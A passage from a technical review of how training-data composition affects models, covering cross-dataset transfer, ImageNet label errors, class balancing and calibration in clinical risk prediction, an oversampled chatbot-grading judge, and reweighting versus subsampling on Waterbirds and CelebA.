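Liu and He also measured transfer between datasets directly. Their six datasets have no labels in common, so they trained networks to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair, and compared the loss on new images. On each dataset, the network trained on that dataset did best. A network trained on equal parts of all six, with the same total number of images, came second or third on every dataset and had the lowest average loss, 1.871 compared with 1.912 for the best network trained on a single dataset. A broad mix is thus a good choice when the deployment distribution is unknown, but training on examples from that distribution is slightly better when they are available. However, the loss on this pairing task is only an indirect sign of accuracy on practical tasks.

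### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*LAION-C* (2025) notes that the ability of models trained on much of the web to generalise remains underexplored, because it is hard to say which test images are new to them. The answers are clearer for narrower tasks. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) compared DINOv2 with older convolutional networks on photographs of diseased leaves, using macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each disease and gives all diseases equal weight. Within a dataset, DINOv2 scored 0.721 and the older networks 0.719. Across 18 pairs of different datasets, DINOv2 averaged 0.451 and the older networks 0.436. Both lost nearly 40% of their score, so DINOv2's pretraining on 142 million images made almost no difference to the loss here. The study attributes the loss to differences in how people took the photographs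 (capture bias) and in how common each disease was (label shift). The results varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for DINOv2.

Network design can still matter. *Beyond ImageNet* (2025) compared eleven small models of similar size, trained with identical procedures, on seven datasets. It scored them on accuracy and consistency, and the scores differed widely. EfficientNet and ConvMixer stayed competitive on images of objects and scenes, while ConvNeXt consistently had the lowest scores.

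Wrong labels complicate all such measurements. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a relabelling of 625 ImageNet classes in which about 5% of the images showed nothing from any ImageNet class. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the labels in the whole validation set are wrong, according to new human annotations. That share rose to 28% among the images that one standard network got wrong, and to 61% among those that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. In ImageNet-v2, 67% of the images that all 66 got wrong were mislabelled.

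The images that all 66 classifiers missed make up 3.8% of the validation set. They include about a fifth of all wrongly labelled images but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. The single standard network missed about 63% of the wrongly labelled images and 20% of the correctly labelled ones, a ratio of about three to one. Requiring all 66 classifiers to fail raises the ratio to about twelve to one, because it excludes a larger share of the correctly labelled images. Only 11% of the images that all 66 missed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what a search for hard cases is meant to find. Guo studied test sets, but a developer who wants to give extra weight in training to the images that models find hardest faces the same problem. Unless somebody checks the labels first, most of that weight may go to wrongly labelled images.

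## Clinical risk models: a different hospital, and a rare outcome made common

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and diagnostic habits, so a model trained to estimate patients' risks at one hospital often does worse at another. Developers also often deliberately overrepresent the outcome they want to predict in the training data, because it is usually rare.

### Performance at another hospital

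*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained to tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of new images.

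This matters because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital alone strongly predicts the diagnosis. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients with an outcome from those without. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. On the pooled images, sorting by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

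A pneumonia network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Only about 40 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the second figure is imprecise, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Zech and colleagues then trained the network on subsets of the data in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new images from those hospitals but not in Indiana. Testing only on images from the same hospitals would not have revealed that the network was using the hospital as a spurious cue.

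Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, supplies a model used in routine care to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. At a typical alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were right. The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap in AUC, because the two evaluations may also have defined sepsis differently.

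### Why developers balance the classes

If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time. A well-trained model may do the same in practice, because many programs flag a patient only when the risk is above 50%, and hardly any patient has a risk that high. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated this situation in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. With an outcome in 1% of patients and a threshold of 50%, the median sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags) was 0%, and the median specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag) was 100%.

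Developers often respond by making the two classes equally common in the training data, through oversampling or subsampling (which medical papers call undersampling). A popular third method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), creates artificial rare cases. It takes a rare case, finds its nearest neighbours (usually five) among the other rare cases, picks one at random and places a new case at a random point on the line between the two. From a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 and a 70-year-old with 160, it might create a 63-year-old with 146.

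### What balancing does to predicted probabilities

The effect of balancing on probabilities follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of patients with the outcome, and let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the frequencies of a patient record x among patients with and without it. The odds of the outcome, meaning its probability divided by the probability of not having it, are then

odds for record x = [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] · [π / (1 − π)]

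Oversampling and subsampling change π to a new share π′ but leave f₁ and f₀ as they were, apart from chance. This is label shift, produced on purpose. A model that fits the new mix correctly therefore gives

new odds = true odds · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Balancing the training set multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the outcome's odds in the training set to its odds in the population. With a prevalence of 1%, the population odds are 1 to 99 and the balanced training odds are 1 to 1, so the ratio is 99. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 5.2, or a probability of 84%. A patient at the average risk of 1% gets 50%. True risks of 20% and 50% become 96% and 99%, so patients with very different risks get almost the same prediction.

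The calibration intercept measures this kind of error. It is the amount one must add to the logarithm of a model's predicted odds to make them right on average, so 0 is ideal and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. If balancing multiplies the odds by 99, the intercept should be −ln 99, or about −4.6. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this in 24 scenarios, with training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors and an outcome in 1%, 10% or 30% of patients. They drew 2,000 training sets for each scenario and tested every model on 100,000 further simulated patients. For the three prevalences, the formula gives intercepts of about −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8, and the median intercepts after balancing were −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower. Without balancing, the medians stayed between −0.05 and 0.03.

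Real patient data show the same pattern. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published risk models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total, changing only the class balance. The table compares some of their measured intercepts with the value the formula gives for a perfectly balanced training set.

| Outcome and type of model | Share with the outcome | Intercept from the formula | Original data | Subsampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
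|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
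| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |

For logistic regression, the formula is almost exact whichever rebalancing method the developer uses. With subsampling, it also works well for the other models. After oversampling or SMOTE, the predictions of boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, sometimes changed much less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that a flexible model can fit the repeated cases in small regions of their own, so the copies hardly affect predictions for other patients.

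Not all of the ten datasets fit this pattern. The logistic model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 on the original data, about as bad as after balancing. Its pipeline may already have given the rare deaths extra weight.

### Correcting the probabilities

Since balancing multiplies all odds by a known number, dividing by that number undoes it. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, give the correction for subsampling in terms of β, the share of common cases that the developer keeps. If the model gives a probability s, the true one is

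p = β·s / (β·s − s + 1)

With β = 1/99, a prediction of 84% becomes 5%. The correction doesn't change the patients' order, so the AUC stays the same. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested such a correction in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than uncorrected models trained on balanced data, and discriminated equally well.

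The same calculation can adapt a well-calibrated model to a hospital with a different prevalence, but only if the developer knows that prevalence. A developer who corrects to 1% when the true prevalence is 3% will give every patient odds about three times too low. The disease must also look the same in both hospitals. If one hospital tests more people and so finds milder cases, the ratio f₁/f₀ changes as well, and no single correction to the odds is right for every patient.

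When the prevalence is unknown, developers can recalibrate by estimating the adjustment from patients whose outcomes they know. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* used patients from a second hospital to test models that predict whether a stroke patient will arrive late. A logistic model gave odds about 1.3 times too low when trained without SMOTE and about 3 times too low when trained with it. SMOTE lowered the predicted risks here, as expected from the formula when the outcome being predicted is the more common one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.122 without SMOTE and 0.180 with it. Recalibration on the second hospital's patients brought the SMOTE model to 0.123, about the same as the simpler model scored without recalibration.

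The correction also assumes that the model learned the balanced mix properly. Oversampling moved the intercept of the intensive-care model only to −0.91, so dividing its odds by the full 21 would make them roughly eight times too low. Subsampling can fail because it leaves too little data. In one scenario tested by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, it left on average 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without for a model with 24 predictors. Ordinary logistic regression did not produce stable weights, and recalibration did not fix the model.

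SMOTE's synthetic patients also do not follow the true distribution f₁. In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) worked out what a model learns from such data when there is plenty of it. At a prevalence of 1%, about 99% of the rare cases in the balanced set are synthetic, so the model essentially compares synthetic patients with common ones. It overestimates the risk where SMOTE creates too many cases and underestimates it where SMOTE creates too few. Because this error varies from patient to patient, dividing all odds by one number cannot remove it. Andersen and colleagues add that interpolation can produce impossible patients, such as one with a value halfway between two categories.

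The size of the error depends on the number of predictors. Xia and Klusowski proved upper bounds on the error of models trained with plain oversampling and with SMOTE. The bound for SMOTE has an extra term of about (1/N₁)^(1/d), where N₁ is the number of rare cases and d the number of predictors. With 1,000 rare cases, this term is 0.03 for two predictors and 0.5 for ten. Halving it with ten predictors would take about 1,000 times as many rare cases. SMOTE's actual error may be smaller than the bound, but in their simulations with logistic regression it was larger than that of plain oversampling almost every time, and the gap grew with the number of predictors.

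Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) derived a similar bound in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* and viewed it more favorably, because the error vanishes as the number of rare cases grows. But developers use SMOTE when they have few rare cases.

### Does balancing improve the ranking of patients?

Balancing the training data does not make logistic regression better at distinguishing patients who will have the outcome from those who won't, which might have justified the distorted probabilities. In every scenario that van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested, the median AUC without balancing was at least as high as with any of the three balancing methods. Subsampling often lowered the AUC, most of all when the outcome was rare, the training set was small and there were many predictors.

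Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to more flexible models. They simulated 18 scenarios, with an outcome in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients, 8 or 16 predictors, and training sets 0.5, 1 or 2 times the recommended minimum size. In each scenario they drew 2,000 datasets and trained 30 models on each, one for each combination of six learning algorithms and five treatments of the data. The treatments were no change, oversampling, subsampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a step that removes cases surrounded by the other class. Two of the six algorithms also balance the classes internally.

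The table gives the median AUC when models use eight predictors, 2% of patients have the outcome and the training sets are the recommended size. A support vector machine fits a boundary that separates the classes with a wide margin. A random forest averages many decision trees, and XGBoost is a type of boosted-tree model.

| Algorithm | Original data | Subsampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
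| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Balancing clearly improved discrimination for the support vector machine and the random forest, but the best balanced model only equalled plain logistic regression on the original data. A developer who tried several algorithms would therefore have gained nothing from balancing in this scenario. The simulated patients came from simple bell-shaped distributions, which suit logistic regression, so the result could differ on more complicated data.

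Balancing worsened calibration here too. When 20% or 2% of patients had the outcome, almost every balanced model overestimated risk, including the two algorithms with internal balancing. Only the random forest with oversampling was often well calibrated. In a case study by Carriero and colleagues on 34,098 intensive-care patients from Boston, 17% of whom died within 90 days, every balanced model overestimated the risk, including that random forest. Balancing improved the ranking of patients only for the support vector machine, and only slightly. The random forest trained on the original data had the highest AUC.

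Recalibration brought the intercepts to zero but did not correct the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme (below 1) or too cautious (above 1). In the table's scenario, the slope of XGBoost fell from 0.84 on the original data to 0.22 with SMOTE, so its predictions were far too close to 0% and 100%. Carriero and colleagues recalibrated by shifting all log-odds by the same amount, which cannot change the slope. Platt scaling, a common alternative, also estimates a slope and would presumably have corrected more of the error. The study's finding that recalibration often fails therefore applies to the simpler method. After that recalibration, balancing still had a slight advantage in a few cases, mainly with subsampling for support vector machines and random forests.

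On the ten real datasets of Andersen and colleagues, AUC fell by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, while the median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. They found only one notable gain in AUC, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements in intensive care. Subsampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118, and its average precision, the measure from the car-detection experiments, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. This suggests that the ranking improved overall but got worse among the patients with the highest scores, the ones a hospital would act on. All of these results are for a 1:1 balance. Andersen and colleagues note that a milder ratio such as 1:4 might distort the probabilities less, but they did not test one.

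### Moving the threshold instead

A developer who balances the classes to flag more patients can get almost the same result by lowering the threshold. At a prevalence of 1%, a balanced model predicts a risk above 50% exactly when the true risk is above 1%. Balancing with a threshold of 50% is therefore equivalent to leaving the classes unbalanced and setting the threshold at the prevalence. Ahmad and colleagues state the general rule that the best classifier flags everyone whose risk is above the prevalence, provided that the error rate is calculated separately for each class and the two rates count equally.

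Van den Goorbergh and colleagues show this on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour near the ovaries, of whom 20% had cancer. Logistic regression on the original data, with a threshold of 50%, detected 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the other women. Either lowering the threshold to the prevalence or balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 50% raised the share of cancers detected to between 69% and 75%, and lowered the share of other women correctly cleared to between 74% and 78%. The AUC was about 0.79 to 0.80 for every model.

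The threshold should depend on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary treatment, so the prevalence isn't necessarily the right one either. Treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, whether the disease is common or rare. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor can apply that threshold directly, and another hospital can choose a different one without retraining the model. Balancing the training data makes this choice implicitly. If the prevalence is 1%, a balanced model's 50% threshold corresponds to an actual risk of 1%. Using it means accepting up to 99 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and the developer may never have considered whether that is reasonable.

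Net benefit measures the harm done when doctors take the distorted probabilities at face value. For a threshold t and N patients it is

(true positives − false positives · t / (1 − t)) / N

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. If a model with a 10% threshold flags 330 of 1,000 patients, 60 of them correctly, its net benefit is (60 − 270/9) / 1,000 = 0.03, equivalent to finding 30 patients per thousand without any unnecessary treatment. In the ovarian study, the balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so doctors who used them at those thresholds would have done better to refer nobody.

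### Arguments for balancing

Some software reports only a yes or no at a fixed threshold of 50%. If nobody can change the threshold, balancing the training data is a workable substitute, provided that no one reads the output as a probability. Subsampling the common cases also saves useful computation when there are millions of them.

Balancing might also make learning itself easier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that it spreads out the low probabilities, where most patients are, so that errors of estimation are less likely to put two patients in the wrong order. A small difference in risk near p grows by a factor of

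β / (p + β·(1 − p))²

With β = 1/99, this factor is about 25 for patients with a risk near 1% and 2.8 for those near 5%. Above about 9% it falls below 1, and balancing brings patients' risks closer together. Balancing improves the ranking of two similar patients if the factor is larger than the increase in typical estimation error from discarding data.

In a simulation with 5% rare cases and training sets of 1,000, the condition held for 89% of the test cases. Full balancing raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities for these cases from 0.30 to 0.75. However, the theory assumes that errors are as large for a patient at 0.1% risk as for one at 50%. Logistic regression usually makes much smaller errors near zero, which may be why van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw no such benefit.

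Xia and Klusowski offer another argument. They assume that the developer wants a model that does well when both classes are equally common, and compare balancing the training data with training on the original data and correcting the odds afterwards. In standard parametric models, their upper bound on the error is larger for the second approach by a factor of 1/√π, where π is the prevalence, or 10 at a prevalence of 1%. At that prevalence, the correction multiplies the odds by 99, which magnifies small errors in low probabilities. Because these are upper bounds, the actual errors may differ by much less than a factor of 10. The argument is also of little use to a hospital that wants accurate risks for its own patients.

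### A language-model judge trained on too many failures

In all these cases, plain oversampling mostly shifts the probabilities and leaves the ranking roughly intact, but in a more complicated task the ranking can suffer as well. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) trained a language model to grade chatbot replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The model scores each reply from 0 to 5 on six aspects, including empathy, crisis handling, the safety of advice and boundaries (whether the chatbot avoids making the user dependent on it). Its training scores combined the grades of three commercial models, with weights informed by a psychologist's ratings.

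Bad replies were rare, so Keeman and Keeman first included every reply with any failing score three times in the training data. But 92% of these replies failed on advice or boundaries, so tripling them mainly added failures of those two kinds. Boundary failures rose from 17% to 36% of the training data, and advice failures from 6% to 13%. The model began to give low scores for advice and boundaries indiscriminately.

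In the next version they left advice and boundary failures at their natural frequency and repeated only the replies that failed in other ways. The table shows how well each version agreed with the target scores. The first three rows use the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and falls when the order or level is wrong.

| Measure | Before training | All failures tripled | Only the scarce kinds repeated |
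|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Share of failing replies found | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Adjusting the scores after training could not replace the new training mix. When Keeman and Keeman recalibrated the version with tripled failures, they recovered only about 16% of the lost agreement on the overall score and found no additional failures. The odds correction would not have been valid here anyway, because a reply with good advice but poor boundaries also counted three times when the model learned to score advice. This changed the mix of replies with good advice as well as their number.

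The repair was incomplete, since agreement on advice and boundaries stayed slightly below that of the untrained model. The evidence is also limited to one model per version, and the 3,000 replies used for the comparison include those in the training set. Still, the result is a useful warning that oversampling "failures" or "rare cases" as a single group gives most of the extra weight to the most common kind of failure.

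## Waterbirds and CelebA: whether reweighting works in deep networks

Deep networks can usually fit every training example, including rare ones. Once a network has done so, giving the rare examples more weight may change nothing. Researchers have studied this problem mostly on two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. Both contain a spurious correlation, meaning that a cue usually matches the right answer but misleads the model on a small group of examples.

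### Two benchmarks with a misleading cue

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, about 95% of the waterbirds are in front of an ocean or a lake, and about 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell whether a person is blond. The misleading cue is gender, because few of the men are blond.

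| Benchmark | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
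| CelebA | Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95%, and wrong for every bird against an unusual background. In CelebA, only 2% of the men are blond, so a male face is strong evidence for "not blond", although gender alone cannot identify blond people because three quarters of the women are not blond either. A model that gets every blond man wrong loses only 0.9 points of average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it does worst) is 0%.

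Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. With ordinary training, its average accuracy on new images was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. On the training images, accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the network had fitted nearly all the exceptions it was shown but often misclassified new ones.

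Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reproduced this behaviour in a linear classifier on simulated data in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Each example had a reliable feature, a misleading feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The reliable feature alone could separate the classes almost perfectly, but gradient descent learned the misleading one faster because its scale was four times as large. The misleading feature gave the right answer for most examples, and the classifier then fitted the exceptions using the noise features, whose random values identify individual training examples but are useless for new ones.

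### Why loss weights can stop mattering

An obvious remedy is to give the 56 waterbirds on land more weight in the loss. Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested the effect of such weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect. The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

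The differently weighted networks mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 versions gave a test image the same label, while networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each of the 17 versions was a majority vote of nine networks, and such votes vary less than single networks do. Still, it makes a large effect of the weighting unlikely.

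The likely explanation comes from linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes a score θ·x, a weighted sum of the input's features, and predicts +1 or −1 according to its sign. For an example with label y, the margin z = y(θ·x) is positive if the prediction is right. The standard logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is almost exactly e^(−z) when the margin is large.

Suppose that some θ classifies every training example correctly. Doubling θ changes no prediction, but it doubles all the margins and so lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps making θ longer. Let c be the length of θ, and let mᵢ be the margin that example i would have if the length were 1. An example with weight wᵢ then contributes approximately

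wᵢ · e^(−c·mᵢ) = e^(−c·(mᵢ − ln(wᵢ)/c))

to the loss. Giving an example a weight of w thus has the same effect as reducing its margin mᵢ by ln(w)/c. For a weight of 99, the reduction is 0.46 when θ has a length of 10, but only 0.0046 when it has a length of 1,000.

As θ grows, the example weights stop affecting its direction. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so gradient descent moves θ towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This is the maximum-margin classifier, which depends only on where the examples closest to the boundary lie. Giving an example a weight of 99 is equivalent to including it 99 times, and since the copies all lie at the same point, the maximum-margin classifier doesn't change.

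*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) credits Soudry and colleagues with proving this convergence for unweighted linear classifiers, and Xu, Ye and Ruan with extending it to weighted ones and, under further assumptions, to nonlinear networks. These results describe training that continues indefinitely. Weights can still have an effect in practice because training stops at some point.

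Regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, can preserve some of that effect. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of θ to the loss. This keeps the length finite, so the shift ln(w)/c doesn't shrink to zero. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the weights' influence, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and doesn't penalise length, did not. But the influence of a given weight depends on the strength of the penalty, and developers have no formula for the penalty that would make rare cases count 99 times as much.

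### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential form of the loss, and not the network's ability to fit all the data. They replace the loss at large margins with one that falls more slowly, roughly as 1/z^α for some positive α. A weighted example then contributes

wᵢ / (c·mᵢ)^α = (1/c^α) · (wᵢ / mᵢ^α)

The length c now scales every example's loss by the same factor, so making θ longer no longer cancels the weights. For linear classifiers that can fit all the data, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the direction that minimizes the sum of wᵢ/mᵢ^α, and this direction still depends on the weights.

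Suppose a rare and a common example lie one unit apart, and the rare one has a weight of 99. The exponential loss puts the boundary between them 0.73 units from the rare example when the length c is 10, 0.52 units when it is 100 and 0.502 units when it is 1,000. As c grows, the boundary approaches the halfway point, where it would lie without weights. With a loss of 1/z, the boundary lies 0.91 units from the rare example for any c.

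Wang and colleagues also analysed test error when one class is τ times as common as the other in training but both are equally common in the test data. They assumed two well-behaved clusters of examples and far more features than examples. The maximum-margin classifier then gets at least one in eight test cases wrong, while the error of a classifier trained with the heavier-tailed loss can fall towards zero as the data grow. This requires a weight of around τ³, which is 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1, whereas the importance weight is 10.

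In experiments with neural networks, including on CelebA, the new loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9 points of test accuracy. Weights can therefore work in networks that fit all their training data. But the best weight is no longer the ratio of the two frequencies, so the developer has to tune it, much like the L2 penalty.

### Copying examples and scaling their gradients

Repeating a rare example 99 times is equivalent to multiplying its loss, and hence its gradient, by 99 in the maximum-margin limit, but the two can have very different effects during training. Suppose the loss on a rare example is a quadratic function of one parameter, and an ordinary training step moves the parameter 5% of the way to its best value for that example. After 99 such steps, one per copy, 0.95⁹⁹ or about 0.6% of the distance remains. A single step with 99 times the gradient covers 495% of the distance,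 so the parameter ends up almost four times as far away on the other side.

Such a jump can also raise the loss on common examples that depend on the same parameter. If the rare example is copied instead, steps for common examples come between the copies, and the parameter settles at a compromise value. A lower learning rate would prevent the jump, but the network would then learn more slowly from the other examples. Sagawa and colleagues implemented their fixed weights by sampling rare groups more often, because an earlier study had found this more effective than similar methods.

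### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Another weakness of fixed weights is that the developer must choose them before training, usually based on group sizes, which may not reflect how hard each group is to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training to minimise the highest average loss among the groups. Some language model developers use the same kind of objective to set the proportions of different texts in their training data.

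Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight q(g) for each group. The weights are positive and add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm

1. picks a group g at random and draws an example from it,
2. computes the loss ℓ on that example and multiplies q(g) by e^(η·ℓ), where η is a small step size,
3. divides all the weights by their sum, and
4. changes the network's parameters by the usual gradient step, multiplied by q(g).

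Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses stay at 2 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After the algorithm has drawn each group ten times, the weights are about 0.86 and 0.14. If the harder group's loss then falls below the other's, the weights begin to move back. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the method approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps.

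Group DRO does not help if the network fits every training example. When the training loss is close to zero in all groups, so is the highest group loss, and there is little left to minimise. With standard settings, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training. On Waterbirds it reached 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues then raised the L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and 86.7% with group DRO. With ordinary training, the same penalties lowered it to 21.3% and 37.8%, because errors on small groups add little to the average loss. Stopping after one pass through the data had a similar effect, with 86.0% and 88.3% for group DRO and 6.7% and 25.0% for ordinary training. Regularisation therefore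 helped the small groups only when the training objective gave them weight.

Even the regularised network was 15.4 points less accurate on new images of waterbirds on land than on those in the training set, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of its training examples and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

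If the loss is convex, the group DRO solution is among the minimisers of the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example case in which group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

Fixed weights also failed in practice on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often occur with the label "contradiction". Sampling every group at the same rate gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

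### Balanced sampling and subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two much simpler methods. Balanced sampling draws all groups equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with subsampling, 87.6% with balanced sampling and 87.1% with group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 85.6%, 84.3% and 86.9%, in the same order. Most of these differences are within the spread between repeated runs. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words in that dataset help classify only a small part of the data, so balancing discards a lot of useful information to remove a mild bias.

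Subsampling can change the result where weights cannot, because it may remove some of the examples closest to the boundary, which determine the maximum-margin classifier. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, fell by 12 points with balanced sampling, 10.3 with group DRO and 1.5 with subsampling.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found a similar contrast when varying network size. Larger networks had lower worst-group accuracy with reweighting and higher worst-group accuracy with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network with subsampling reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 74.4% for a small network with reweighting. Their average accuracy was almost the same.

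Idrissi and colleagues point out that balanced sampling is close to subsampling when training stops early. During one pass over CelebA, balanced sampling draws about 40,700 images from each group. It uses each image of a blond man about 29 times, but only about 44% of the images in the two largest groups. With more passes, it uses nearly all of them, and the network has more opportunity to memorise the images of blond men.

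Surprisingly, 224 images are enough to reach 89% on Waterbirds. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it probably needed only a little more information to separate the two kinds of bird. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether such benchmarks are too easy.

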